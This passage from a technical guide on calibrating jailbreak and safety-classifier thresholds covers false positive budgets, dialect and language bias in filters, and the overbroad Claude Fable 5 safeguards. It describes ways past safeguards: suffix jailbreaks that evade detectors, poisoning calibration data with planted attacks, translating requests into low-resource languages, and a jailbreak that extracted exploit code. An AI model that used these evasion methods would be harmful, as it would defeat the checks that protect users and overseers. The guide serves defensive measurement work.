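An operator who sees too many false alarms or missed attacks can first measure the realized FPR on local harmless prompts to see whether moving the threshold would help. If the FPR is far from the budget, the threshold is wrong for that traffic. MTK's Dolly threshold was too low for ToxicChat, and resetting it brought the FPR back to about 5%.

If the FPR is on target and the detector still misses an attack family, the problem is in the scores. No threshold within the budget will catch those attacks. AUROC helps to show how the scores fail, as in these results for SAA on Llama-3 at a 5% FPR:

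| Detector | AUROC for SAA | SAA prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 0.090 | 0% |
| Linear probe | 0.586 | 0% |
| GradSafe | 0.832 | 0.8% |
| MTK | 0.918 | 0.2% |
| Perplexity filter | 1.000 | 100% |

HiddenDetect ranks SAA prompts backwards, scoring a random harmless prompt above a random attack 91% of the time. The linear probe does little better than guessing. MTK ranks the attacks well overall, but not above the few highest-scoring harmless prompts, which determine a strict threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues call this an operating-point failure. Catching these attacks requires accepting more false alarms or changing the detector, but the name could mislead an operator into thinking that a new threshold would fix the problem.

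The perplexity filter catches every SAA prompt here, even at a 1% FPR, because the suffixes look like gibberish. It does badly on fluent attacks, and at a 5% FPR it catches only 23.3% of attacks on average across all 12 families. An operator could run it alongside MTK, but would have to split the allowed false positives between the two.

The same change in traffic can require different fixes in different detectors. The email detector in *Defusing Explosive Prompts* still ranked long texts well and needed only a new threshold. By contrast, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes trained on short inputs to detect requests for help with cyberattacks failed to generalize to long ones. Training on long inputs was possible, but it cost more than ten times as much to reach similar results.

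### Changing the reference examples

Tehabsim and colleagues tested whether adding examples of a missed attack to the reference bank would improve MTK. They replaced 200 of its 800 malicious references with prompts built like SAA attacks. None of these prompts appeared in the test. As a control, they replaced the same 200 references with ordinary malicious prompts. Both times, they reset the threshold for a 5% FPR. Each cell gives MTK's detection rate for SAA, followed by its average for the other 11 families.

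| Model | Original bank | Ordinary replacements | SAA-like replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0%, 61.0% | 0.0%, 55.5% | 70.6%, 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2%, 78.5% | 0.2%, 78.9% | 100%, 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8%, 47.2% | 35.7%, 41.7% | 32.4%, 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1%, 56.3% | 0.9%, 55.9% | 100%, 49.2% |

These are averages over three reference banks, so the figures for the original bank differ from the earlier ones.

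With the new references, detection of SAA on Llama-3 and Vicuna rose from almost nothing to 100%, while detection of the other families fell by about six or seven percentage points. On Mistral, detection of SAA fell too, and average detection of the other families dropped to 9.5%.

MTK's formula helps explain this because it measures how unusual a prompt's ranks are, not whether the prompt is malicious. On Llama-2, Llama-3 and Vicuna, SAA prompts had fewer malicious references ahead of their nearest harmless neighbors than ordinary harmless prompts did. Adding references that resemble SAA prompts can give those prompts close malicious neighbors and make the prompts' ranks stand out. But it also changes the ranks of every other prompt, including the harmless ones that determine the threshold. On Mistral, SAA prompts already had more malicious neighbors than harmless prompts did, so the same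 change had a different effect.

When Tehabsim and colleagues kept the test prompts fixed and randomly drew new reference banks from the same sources, detection of SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100% between draws. MTK's published code uses one random seed for each model. On Mistral, that seed gives 100% detection of SAA, but the median over 50 seeds was 30.3%. The published seeds ranked first or second by average AUROC on all four models. The researchers don't speculate about why, but they recommend reporting results over several draws. A developer could publish the lowest, median and highest detection rate for each attack family.

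### Setting a threshold at a new site

An operator who installs a detector at a new site can reset its threshold like this:

1. Collect harmless prompts from the site's own traffic, spread over many users and times of day.
2. Score them all with the exact version of the detector that will run.
3. Read the highest-scoring prompts and remove any attacks.
4. Put the threshold where the budgeted share of the remaining prompts, or somewhat less, lies above it.
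5. Measure the FPR on a second set of local prompts, and the detection rate for each attack family at the new threshold.

The words "or somewhat less" allow for sampling error. If the operator has 200 harmless prompts and a budget of 5%, as in the Dolly test, the quantile rule leaves ten prompts above the threshold. But another 200 prompts from the same users would have given a different threshold, and the true FPR could be well above or below 5%.

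Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, give an exact formula. If m of n independent calibration prompts score above the threshold and no scores are tied, the chance that the true FPR exceeds a is

Σ C(n, i) × aⁱ × (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to m

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i prompts from n. This gives the following results for 200 prompts:

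| Prompts above the threshold | Average true FPR | Chance that it exceeds 5% | Chance that it exceeds 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5% | 58% | 7% |
| 9 | 5.0% | 45% | 4% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 3% | below 0.1% |

The plain rule therefore gives a true rate above its limit more than half the time, and above 8% about one time in 14. In Tong and colleagues' simulation of 1,000 datasets, about half of the thresholds set in the usual way gave error rates above the limit. Cross-validation, which splits the data into parts and averages the error over them, did no better.

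The average in the first row is above 5% because of a small bias. Berlin, a researcher at the security company Cisco, explains it in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (2026). The 200 scores divide the scale into 201 gaps, and a new score is equally likely to fall into any of them. If ten scores lie above the threshold, so do 11 gaps, and the average true FPR is 11/201, or 5.5%. Leaving nine prompts above the threshold removes the bias, but the true FPR still varies by chance from one sample of prompts to another.

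An operator who wants 95% confidence that the true FPR is at most 5% can leave only four of the 200 prompts above the threshold. The true FPR is then 2.5% on average, so the detector misses more attacks than it would at 5%. A larger sample reduces this loss. With 2,000 prompts, 83 could lie above the threshold, and the average true FPR would be 4.2%. The smallest sample that can give this confidence is 59 prompts, with none above the threshold.

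The number of prompts used to set a threshold can determine whether a filter catches few or all of the attacks in a family. MTK's detection of SAA on Llama-2 jumps from 11.4% to 100% between FPRs of 5.4% and 7.6%, or 27 and 38 false alarms out of 500 in the test data. If those rates are accurate, an operator who sets the threshold on 200 prompts has about an even chance of catching 11.4% or less of these attacks and a 10% chance of catching them all. Two operators with the same detector and the same kind of users could therefore honestly report detection rates of 11.4% and 100%.

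Samaraweera and Shekhar measured this luck in *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision–Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026). Their detector looks for a hidden statistical mark that shows whether a particular model wrote a text. They chose 200 of 1,000 unmarked texts at random to set a threshold for a 5% FPR, then measured the rate on the other 800. Over 20 random splits, the measured rate ranged from 2.4% to 8.6%. Part of that spread comes from the 800 test texts rather than the threshold. They recommend publishing the spread along with the result.

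Berlin's rule for planning a sample works like the rule of 30, but with 95% confidence and any relative error r that the operator will accept. For a target FPR of p, the number of harmless prompts needed is

n ≈ 4 / (r² × p)

| Target FPR | Harmless prompts for ±50% | Harmless prompts for ±25% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| 0.1% | 16,000 | 64,000 |
| 0.01% | 160,000 | 640,000 |

By the same rule, 200 prompts and a 5% target give a relative error of about ±63%, or a range of roughly 2% to 8%. These calculations, like the rules of 3 and 30, assume that the prompts are independent.

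### Attacks hidden in the calibration data

The drawback of local traffic is that, unlike Dolly, it may contain real attacks. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) shows that such attacks usually make a detector too lenient. The operator means to let a set share of harmless prompts score above the threshold, but attacks tend to score high and take up part of that share, so the threshold ends up too high.

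Suppose an operator has 10,000 prompts, including 50 attacks that all score higher than any harmless prompt, and wants a 1% FPR. If the operator sets the threshold so that 1% of all prompts, or 100, score above it, the detector flags the 50 attacks and only 50 of the 9,950 harmless prompts. The true FPR is about half of what the operator intended, so the threshold is too high, and new attacks that score slightly below it get through.

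The operator might try to fix this by deleting the highest scores, but that can go too far:

| What the operator does | Harmless prompts above the threshold | True FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the attacks in | 50 | 0.5% |
| Deletes the 100 highest scores | 149 | 1.5% |
| Reads the highest-scoring prompts and removes only attacks | 99 | 1.0% |

In the second row, the operator deletes 50 harmless prompts along with the attacks. The threshold then flags 1% of the remaining 9,900 prompts, or 99, and would also have flagged the 50 deleted ones.

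Bashari and colleagues recommend the third method, which doesn't require the operator to label the whole sample. In this example, a reviewer can start with the highest-scoring prompts and read down until they have found about 100 harmless ones, which means reading about 150 of the 10,000. The reviewer won't find attacks with low scores, but removing those would barely change the threshold. Bashari and colleagues tested the method on general outlier-detection data rather than jailbreaks.

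Contamination matters most when attacks are about as common as the false alarms the operator will accept. If 2% of the sample were attacks with very high scores and the operator accepted a 1% false alarm rate, the threshold would fall in the middle of the attack scores. The detector would raise no false alarms but would miss half of the attacks it could easily have caught.

An attacker could also do this on purpose, by sending many obvious attacks from throwaway accounts while the operator is collecting data. Bashari and colleagues' guarantees don't cover deliberate attacks. Khilar (2026) tested something similar in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* and found that a slowly growing campaign during the calibration period sharply reduced every detector's detection rate. Operators can make such attacks harder by limiting how many prompts each account contributes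 to the data and by checking any large rise in the threshold before using it.

### New traffic and new releases

A threshold that was right at installation can become wrong later. Khilar studied monitors designed to detect groups of accounts working together to copy a model's abilities. With thresholds set once on early weeks of WildChat, the monitors raised an alarm in 12% of later weeks that had no such campaign, against a target of 1%. These rates are per week, not per prompt, but a jailbreak filter's harmless traffic can change in the same way when a school term starts or a new app sends its users to the model.

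The detector can also change while the traffic stays the same. Retraining usually changes the scores, so a threshold of 0.8 might flag one harmless request in 1,000 with the old version and one in 200 with the new one. Customers may not know that there is a new version.

Cisco, which sells such detectors, says it tries to prevent this by converting each new model's raw scores to a fixed scale. Before each release, it fits the conversion using the model's scores on a set of harmless traffic. On the fixed scale, 0.30 always stands for a 1% FPR, 0.50 for 0.1% and 0.70 for 0.01%. A customer can set alerts at 0.30 and blocking at 0.50, and keep those settings from one release to the next. Fitting the conversion requires no attack data, and Cisco has published the code.

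This is a vendor's description of its own practice, and the published evidence for it is narrow. Berlin tested the conversion on card payments, fitting it on 59,706 legitimate transactions and checking it on 139,315 others. The FPR was 1.02% for a target of 1%, and 0.1005% for a target of 0.1%. But the test used one model and a random split of one dataset, so it didn't cover a retrained detector or a change in traffic. Cisco gives no rates from before and after a release of its own AI security products.

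Both Cisco's post and Berlin's paper say the method works only while harmless traffic stays much the same, which it did not when Tehabsim and colleagues moved from Dolly to ToxicChat. If Cisco fits one conversion for all customers, that conversion also holds only for their combined traffic. A law firm and a games company could both block at 0.50 and have very different false positive rates, so each customer would still have to check the rate on its own prompts.

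A constant FPR can also hide large changes in what the detector catches. Tehabsim and colleagues reset MTK's threshold to give a 5% FPR after every change of references, much as Cisco does for a release. A customer using Mistral would have seen about the same number of false alarms after the SAA-like references were added, while average detection of the other 11 attack families fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. Berlin relies on a separate comparison of detection rates before release to catch such changes. Vendors could publish that comparison for each attack family with every new version, next to the FPR they promise to keep.

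## Safety filters across languages and dialects

An operator can reset a threshold for each site, but users of a single site may write in dozens of languages. In NIST's tests, a shared threshold gave some groups about 100 times as many false matches as others. AI safety filters also make different errors for different groups, but the group that fares worst varies by filter.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews the early evidence, which came from filters for offensive language. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on widely used hate speech data were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The same year, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found racial bias in all five. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues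 (2025) found that reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, were about 4% less accurate on African American Language.

### Five English dialects

In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) tested three filters that can screen text prompts for image generators. They took 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts in Standard American English and had GPT-5.4 rewrite each one in five other dialects. NSFW-T flags prompts that score above 0.5, and LatentGuard flags those that score above 9.0131 on its own scale. The third filter, OpenAI's Moderation API, scores each category of harm separately.

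Each cell gives the false positive rate, followed by the miss rate.

| English dialect | NSFW-T | LatentGuard | OpenAI Moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6%, 28.4% | 3.8%, 62.7% | 0.2%, 70.0% |
| African American | 32.4%, 11.9% | 8.1%, 47.6% | 0.1%, 73.1% |
| Chicano | 43.8%, 23.9% | 2.8%, 54.8% | 0.2%, 71.8% |
| Singaporean | 21.3%, 25.9% | 8.6%, 58.1% | 0.3%, 71.5% |
| Indian | 15.7%, 30.6% | 1.3%, 65.4% | 0.2%, 70.2% |
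| Jamaican | 8.0%, 26.8% | 6.5%, 58.3% | 0.2%, 74.6% |

NSFW-T flags nearly three times as many harmless prompts in Chicano English as in Standard American English, but only half as many in Jamaican English. OpenAI's filter raises too few false alarms to compare dialects (about five in 2,400 prompts, or 0.2%), but it misses slightly more harmful prompts in most dialects. It caught 31.9% of harmful prompts in Standard German and only 24.1% in Bavarian.

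NSFW-T flags more harmless prompts and misses fewer harmful ones in African American English than in Standard American English, as it would with a lower threshold. If the scores for harmful and harmless prompts follow equally wide bell curves, their averages are about 1.6 standard deviations apart in both dialects, so a separate threshold for African American English could give the two dialects similar error rates. In Chicano English, the averages are only 0.9 standard deviations apart. Raising the threshold to cut the false positive rate there to 15.6% would miss about 56% of harmful prompts, so the model itself needs to change.

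Kim and colleagues don't claim that their machine-translated prompts represent real speakers. In one prompt about a skateboarder, GPT-5.4 changed "dynamic jump trick" to "sick jump trick", and NSFW-T's score rose from 0.05 to 0.92, possibly in part because of the word "sick".

The researchers also checked whether the filters react to dialect specifically or to any unfamiliar text. They added random typos to the standard prompts until each prompt's representation in a language model had shifted as far as it did for the dialect version. Typos barely changed NSFW-T's false positive rate. They raised LatentGuard's in all five comparisons, by 2.5 to 5.2 percentage points. Dialect raised LatentGuard's rate in three comparisons, by 2.7 to 4.8 points, and lowered it for Chicano and Indian English. Typos matched to Jamaican English lowered OpenAI's detection rate by 2.8 points, compared with 4.6 points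 for the dialect itself. The evidence that dialect causes false alarms is therefore strong only for NSFW-T.

### Eleven languages

Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems on hate speech examples that native speakers had written or checked. The table below covers three of them, a toxicity classifier and the guard models PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard. Guard models are language models trained to judge whether text is safe. The toxicity classifier and PolyGuard used a threshold of 0.5. For Qwen3Guard, an output of "Unsafe" counted as a flag.

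Each cell gives the share of harmless examples flagged, followed by the share of hateful examples missed.

| Language | Toxicity classifier | Qwen3Guard (8B) | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 51.8%, 42.1% | 26.2%, 8.6% | 60.7%, 0.7% |
| French | 41.9%, 54.3% | 30.3%, 12.1% | 63.0%, 5.0% |
| Portuguese | 57.8%, 24.6% | 25.6%, 12.3% | 63.6%, 3.6% |
| Polish | 40.7%, 45.7% | 31.1%, 18.6% | 63.9%, 2.9% |
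| Arabic | 43.9%, 51.7% | 28.7%, 63.4% | 69.0%, 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 57.7%, 18.6% | 19.9%, 77.1% | 56.7%, 40.0% |

The false positive rates are high because the harmless examples are difficult to classify. Many mention minority groups or quote hate speech to condemn it. The hateful examples contain no slurs or swear words. The study also used both guard models outside their intended task of judging requests to a chatbot. All three researchers have ties to a company that sells a competing approach, though they tested none of its products.

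For the guard models, misses vary far more between languages than false positives do, the reverse of NIST's results for face recognition. However, a false positive rate of 60% can't rise a hundredfold, so the test can't show how much false positives would vary between languages at the low rates most operators need.

Some variation between languages is also due to chance. If ten languages had 100 independent examples each and the same true error rate of 10%, the best and worst measured rates would differ by 9.2 percentage points on average. Sabadin and colleagues estimated the gap that chance would produce by shuffling results among languages, keeping examples built from the same template together. For Qwen3Guard, the gap in false positives was no larger than chance would produce. The gap in misses was 68.6 points, compared with 23.5 expected by chance.

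Qwen3Guard's lowest false positive rate is for Hindi in Latin letters, where it misses the most hate. A report that gave only false positive rates would make the filter look as if it worked best there. *BabelSafe* (2026), another multilingual test, reduces this risk by highlighting low false positive rates only for models that catch at least half of the harmful examples. *X-Guard* (2025) reports accuracy, precision and recall for many languages, but its recall equals its accuracy for every language from Lao to Quechua. This happens when recall is averaged over safe and unsafe text in proportion to their numbers, so readers can't use it as a detection rate.

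A separate threshold for each language would not fix the guard models' misses. Qwen3Guard's AUROC is 0.84 in English but 0.59 in Arabic and 0.54 in Hindi, barely better than guessing. The toxicity classifier's typical score for harmless text ranges from 0.03 in French to 0.83 in Portuguese, so separate thresholds could even out its errors across languages, but it would still rank examples poorly in every language.

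### Why the errors differ

One possible cause is a lack of training data. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that African American Language makes up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major training datasets, partly because filters remove it. Kim and colleagues tested this explanation by retraining the type of model behind NSFW-T. When they trained it only on Standard American English, false positive rates in the other dialects differed from the rate for Standard American English by 11.5 percentage points on average. When 1% of the training prompts (about 42) were in other dialects, the difference fell to 0.1 points.

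The fix may be harder in practice, because the training and test prompts came from the same translator. The harmful and harmless prompts also came from different collections, which can make them easy to tell apart. PolyGuard was trained on data that included Arabic and Hindi, yet it ranked examples in those languages no better than Qwen3Guard did. Increasing Qwen3Guard's size from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters raised its average AUROC in the other nine languages from 0.65 to 0.81, but left its Hindi AUROC at 0.54.

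Tokenization, the way a model splits text into pieces, could also matter. A model may break an unfamiliar spelling into many short fragments that carry little meaning. None of these studies changed only the tokenizer, so this explanation is untested here. A model can also learn to treat an alphabet as a sign of unsafe content. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes training data designed to stop non-Latin script alone from raising the unsafe score.

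Some words are harmful only when certain people say them, and a filter often can't identify the speaker from a single message. According to Sabadin and colleagues, a 2021 study tested four systems on harmless sentences in which people use a slur for their own group. The systems classified only about 18% to 40% of these sentences correctly, but they classified harmless swearing almost perfectly.

Labels can be biased. When Sap and colleagues told annotators the likely dialect of a tweet, the annotators became less likely to call it offensive. In a 2022 study, people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Labels also affect measured error rates. French annotators called 55% of the supposedly harmless French examples hateful, so many of the "false positives" in French may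 not be errors.

### The European reporting duty

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online intermediaries, such as social networks, to publish figures on automated moderation. These must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" (Article 15(1)(e), reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*). Most small companies are exempt. Under Article 42(2), very large platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must break these indicators down by official EU language.

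The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) includes a template for platforms to report accuracy, precision and recall "for automatically removed content". Reporting the false positive rate is optional. Platforms should also describe, "where possible", how errors vary between groups, such as demographic categories. Language refers to the language of the content, not the user's.

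Taken literally, the template makes two of its three figures useless. If the sample contains only items that the software removed, recall is always 100% and accuracy equals precision. To make recall and accuracy informative, a platform has to include content that the software left up. The platform can decide which content to include and is asked to describe its method.

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the first reports under the template, from eight platforms for the second half of 2025. The platforms' overall figures show that they measured very different populations. If v is the share of items that break the rules, then

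1 − accuracy = v × [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision]

The first term in the brackets covers missed violations and the second covers false alarms. Solving for v gives the last column below, if each platform's three figures describe the same items.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share breaking the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | below 1% |
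| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | 74% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |

YouTube's figures could describe a sample of everything people post. They imply that its software wrongly flags only about one harmless item in 400,000 but catches almost no violations. TikTok's figures imply a sample in which nearly everything breaks the rules. Comparing the two platforms' recall therefore doesn't show whose software works better. Snapchat's figures can't all describe the same items, because precision of 94% and recall of 95% would require accuracy of at least about 89%, which is higher than the accuracy it reports.

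Social Media Today explains the same two TikTok percentages more fully. TikTok's automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review, and 97.6% of their decisions were confirmed as correct. The 93.8% figure can't account for violations that nobody noticed, and if TikTok reported it as recall, a "miss" may simply be a violation that a person dealt with.

The breakdown by language was also uneven. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages, while X covered seven. TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat reported by country instead, and Snapchat explained that it generally doesn't track the language of content. Pinterest gave neither breakdown. Trujillo and colleagues contradict themselves about LinkedIn.

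Even full compliance would leave out the worst results in Sabadin and colleagues' study, which were for Arabic and Hindi, because neither is an official EU language, and Bavarian would count as German. *Trading nuance for scale?* (2025) points out that the EU's public database of moderation decisions lacks language-specific data, so outsiders can't use it to fill the gap.

### Measuring errors without knowing the group

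Providers often don't know a user's ethnicity or first language, and asking would raise privacy concerns, so it is hard to measure the false positive rate for each group. The overall rate sets only a loose upper limit on any group's rate. If the overall rate is f and a group writes a share g of the harmless messages, the group's rate can be as high as f/g. With an overall rate of 0.1%, a group that writes 1% of the harmless messages could have a rate of 10%.

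A provider can instead identify the language of each message and compare how often the filter flags messages in each language. When attacks are rare, the share flagged is close to the false positive rate. But software may fail to identify the language of short or mixed-language messages, and attackers switch languages. In a 2023 study that Sabadin and colleagues cite, translating harmful requests into languages with little training data raised the success rate against GPT-4's safeguards from under 1% to as much as 79%. A high flag rate in one of these languages might reflect real attacks, so someone who reads the language has to check a sample of the flagged messages.

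Paired tests like those of Kim and colleagues require no information about users. The tester writes the same request in two dialects and counts how often the filter flags only one version. Native speakers should write or check the prompts. Sabadin and colleagues estimate that if one language has an error rate of 20% and the others have 10%, a test with about 200 examples per language has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the higher rate is 15%, the same chance of detection requires about 800 examples per language.

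A paired test doesn't show how many real users write in the affected way. To find out, a provider can look for users with repeated false alarms and read a sample of their messages. If many of them write Hindi in Latin letters, the provider has found an affected group without asking users about their identity.

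## Claude Fable 5: publishing how often safeguards fire

A classifier can also give many false alarms for people in one profession. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it added classifiers that checked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. If one flagged a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback. Another classifier checked for distillation, in which somebody collects a model's answers to train a competing model.

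Anthropic deliberately made these safeguards broad. It thought Fable 5's skills in biology and hacking could help attackers cause serious harm, and it didn't want to delay the whole model's release until its classifiers were more precise. Most requests about biology and chemistry therefore went to Opus. Anthropic stated that the safeguards triggered "on average, in less than 5% of sessions".

Users quickly found harmless requests that triggered the safeguards. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered them. Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, complained that Fable rejected even a request to read a blog post, according to SC Media. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Andrej Karpathy, who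 had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

### What 5% of sessions leaves out

An average over all sessions can be low even if nearly every session in one field has a fallback. Suppose 2% of sessions are about biology and 90% of those have a fallback, while the rate for all other sessions is 3%. The average is then 4.7%, which fits Anthropic's statement but is little help to a biologist estimating their own rate.

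Outside testers found rates well above 5% on harder material. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collects their figures:

| Test | Share of tasks that Fable 5 refused or passed to Opus |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (ten tests of useful work) | about 8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 9% |
| Agents' Last Exam (long tasks for agents) | about 35% |
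| Vals AI's questions on biology and cybersecurity | nearly 100% |

An unsigned test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, used 120 harmless exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects. Opus 4.8 answered all of them. Fable 5's safeguards blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes. They also blocked 11 on virology, nine on college chemistry and eight on college medicine, but none on mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security.

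The test's overall false positive rate was 36%, but that figure depends on which subjects the tester chose. The samples are also small enough that a gap as large as 15 to 11 between high-school biology and virology would occur about 10% of the time even if the true rates were equal. The test's rate of zero for computer security conflicts with Vals AI's result of nearly 100%, perhaps because the exam questions tested knowledge and Vals AI's required practical work. A security engineer would need the rate for tasks like their own.

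### Sessions, requests and traffic

Discussions of Fable 5 also mix up rates that count different things. Heloir Yan objects in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a session is not a request. If a session has 20 requests and each has the same independent chance of being flagged, a rate of 5% per session corresponds to about 0.26% per request.

Flags on Fable 5 are unlikely to be independent of one another. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results. Switching back to Fable after a fallback may trigger another, because the original request is still in the conversation. One doubtful message can therefore produce several flagged requests but only one flagged session.

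The share of requests that Opus answers can be higher than the share the classifier flags, because after a fallback the app stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. If the classifier flags only the fifth of 20 requests in a conversation and the user doesn't switch back, Opus answers 16 of them.

Fable 5's original safeguards against help with frontier AI development, such as designing chips to train large models, affected about 0.03% of traffic. Willison (2026) quotes this figure from the first version of the model's system card, the document in which Anthropic reports its safety tests. Noqta instead gives about 0.05% of tasks. Both figures cover only these safeguards, so neither contradicts the 5% overall fallback rate.

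Anthropic also estimated that the 0.03% was concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If those organizations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguards would have affected about 30% of their requests. AI developers probably send more traffic than the average customer, which would lower their rate, but it could still be hundreds of times the overall rate.

### Which fallbacks count as false positives

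A fallback rate includes both correct flags and false alarms, and the split depends on what the developer intends to block. For cybersecurity, Anthropic has published four categories:

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development | Block until Anthropic has better controls on who gets access |
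| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches | Allow |

Security companies do penetration testing every day with their clients' permission. A fallback during such a test is correct under Anthropic's rules, even though the tester has done nothing harmful. The usual definition of a false positive includes this fallback because the request was harmless. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, a version released in September, counts only requests flagged against the developer's intentions, which excludes it.

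The same classifier can look accurate or useless depending on how its developer defines a false positive. In September, Anthropic's help page listed biology among the categories with the lowest false positive rates, but Anthropic also advised professional biologists there not to rely on Fable for research. Both statements make sense if Anthropic counts fallbacks on virology and drug design as correct. A developer who publishes a false positive rate should therefore also publish the share of all requests in each field that the classifier flags, because that share doesn't depend on the definition.

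False positives can cost users money, too. At launch, Anthropic didn't charge for requests that a classifier blocked before any output. By September it charged for these requests in biology, distillation and frontier AI development, to discourage coordinated attacks on the safeguards. It limited charges to those categories because it considered their false positive rates the lowest.

### The safety margin

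Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that its classifiers also flag requests the company knows are probably harmless. Anthropic calls these requests the safety margin. A request has to look clearly safe to pass, so the classifiers miss fewer harmful requests but flag more harmless ones. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Suppose a request for malware scores 0.9 and an attacker can rewrite it to score 0.7. A threshold of 0.8 would let the rewritten request through, while a threshold of 0.5 would still stop it. But a margin can't stop an attack that makes a request look completely ordinary, as the SAA jailbreaks did to the detector HiddenDetect.

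Amazon researchers soon found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. After the US government learned of this, it imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and argued that the jailbreak had reached only low-risk material.

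Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how many more.

### A fallback costs less than a refusal

Anthropic argues that an answer from Opus is far better for the user than a refusal, and Vals AI's results support this. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 55.56% when refusals counted as failures and 93.18% when Opus answered the questions Fable 5 had refused, so Opus must have correctly answered about 38% of all the questions.

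A cheaper false alarm justifies a lower threshold. The earlier example of an injection detector had one attack in 100,000 messages, a cost of $1,000 for a miss and $1 for a false alarm. Suppose the same score curves describe a jailbreak filter, and that a fallback costs a harmless user only a tenth as much as a refusal:

| Response to a flagged request | Best threshold (log-likelihood ratio) | False positive rate | Detection rate |
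|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 4.6 | 0.12% | 49% |
| Fallback that gives attackers no useful help | 2.3 | 1.2% | 77% |
| Fallback that gives attackers half as much help | 3.0 | 0.62% | 69% |

With a harmless fallback model, the best threshold produces about ten times as many false alarms, but the total harm from them hardly changes. The last row applies if the fallback model can still do some of what the attacker wants. Catching the attack then prevents only half the damage, which justifies fewer false alarms. The case for a broad classifier with a fallback depends partly on how dangerous the fallback model is, so it has to be reconsidered whenever the developer replaces that model. In August, Anthropic was sending flagged biology requests to the newer Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8.

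The effect of a false alarm also differs between products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 explains that the web and mobile apps switch to Opus automatically, but developers who connect their own software get a refusal by default. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, warn these developers that they must request the fallback in every call, including retries and calls by subagents (agents that handle part of a larger task). If a developer omits the request from one call, a false alarm can stop a long job. The same threshold can therefore be reasonable in the app and too low for a developer's software.

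Even a successful fallback can inconvenience users in ways that a score on exam questions doesn't measure. One user complained that anyone who wanted an answer from Opus would have asked Opus, and that to get back to Fable they had to stop the reply, change the model and try again. Testers who used Anthropic's coding tool had to search its logs to find out which model had done each task.

### The August revision

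On 7 August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a new biology classifier that reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic made the change in several steps:

1. It rewrote the classifier's constitution, a set of written rules about which content to block and which to allow, and described harmless uses in more detail.
2. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the new rules.
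3. It produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier.
4. It checked that the classifier still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research.

Students and patients should see far fewer fallbacks on questions about coursework, symptoms or lab results. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus. Anthropic says that dangerous work in these fields can look like ordinary research. For example, people who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against.

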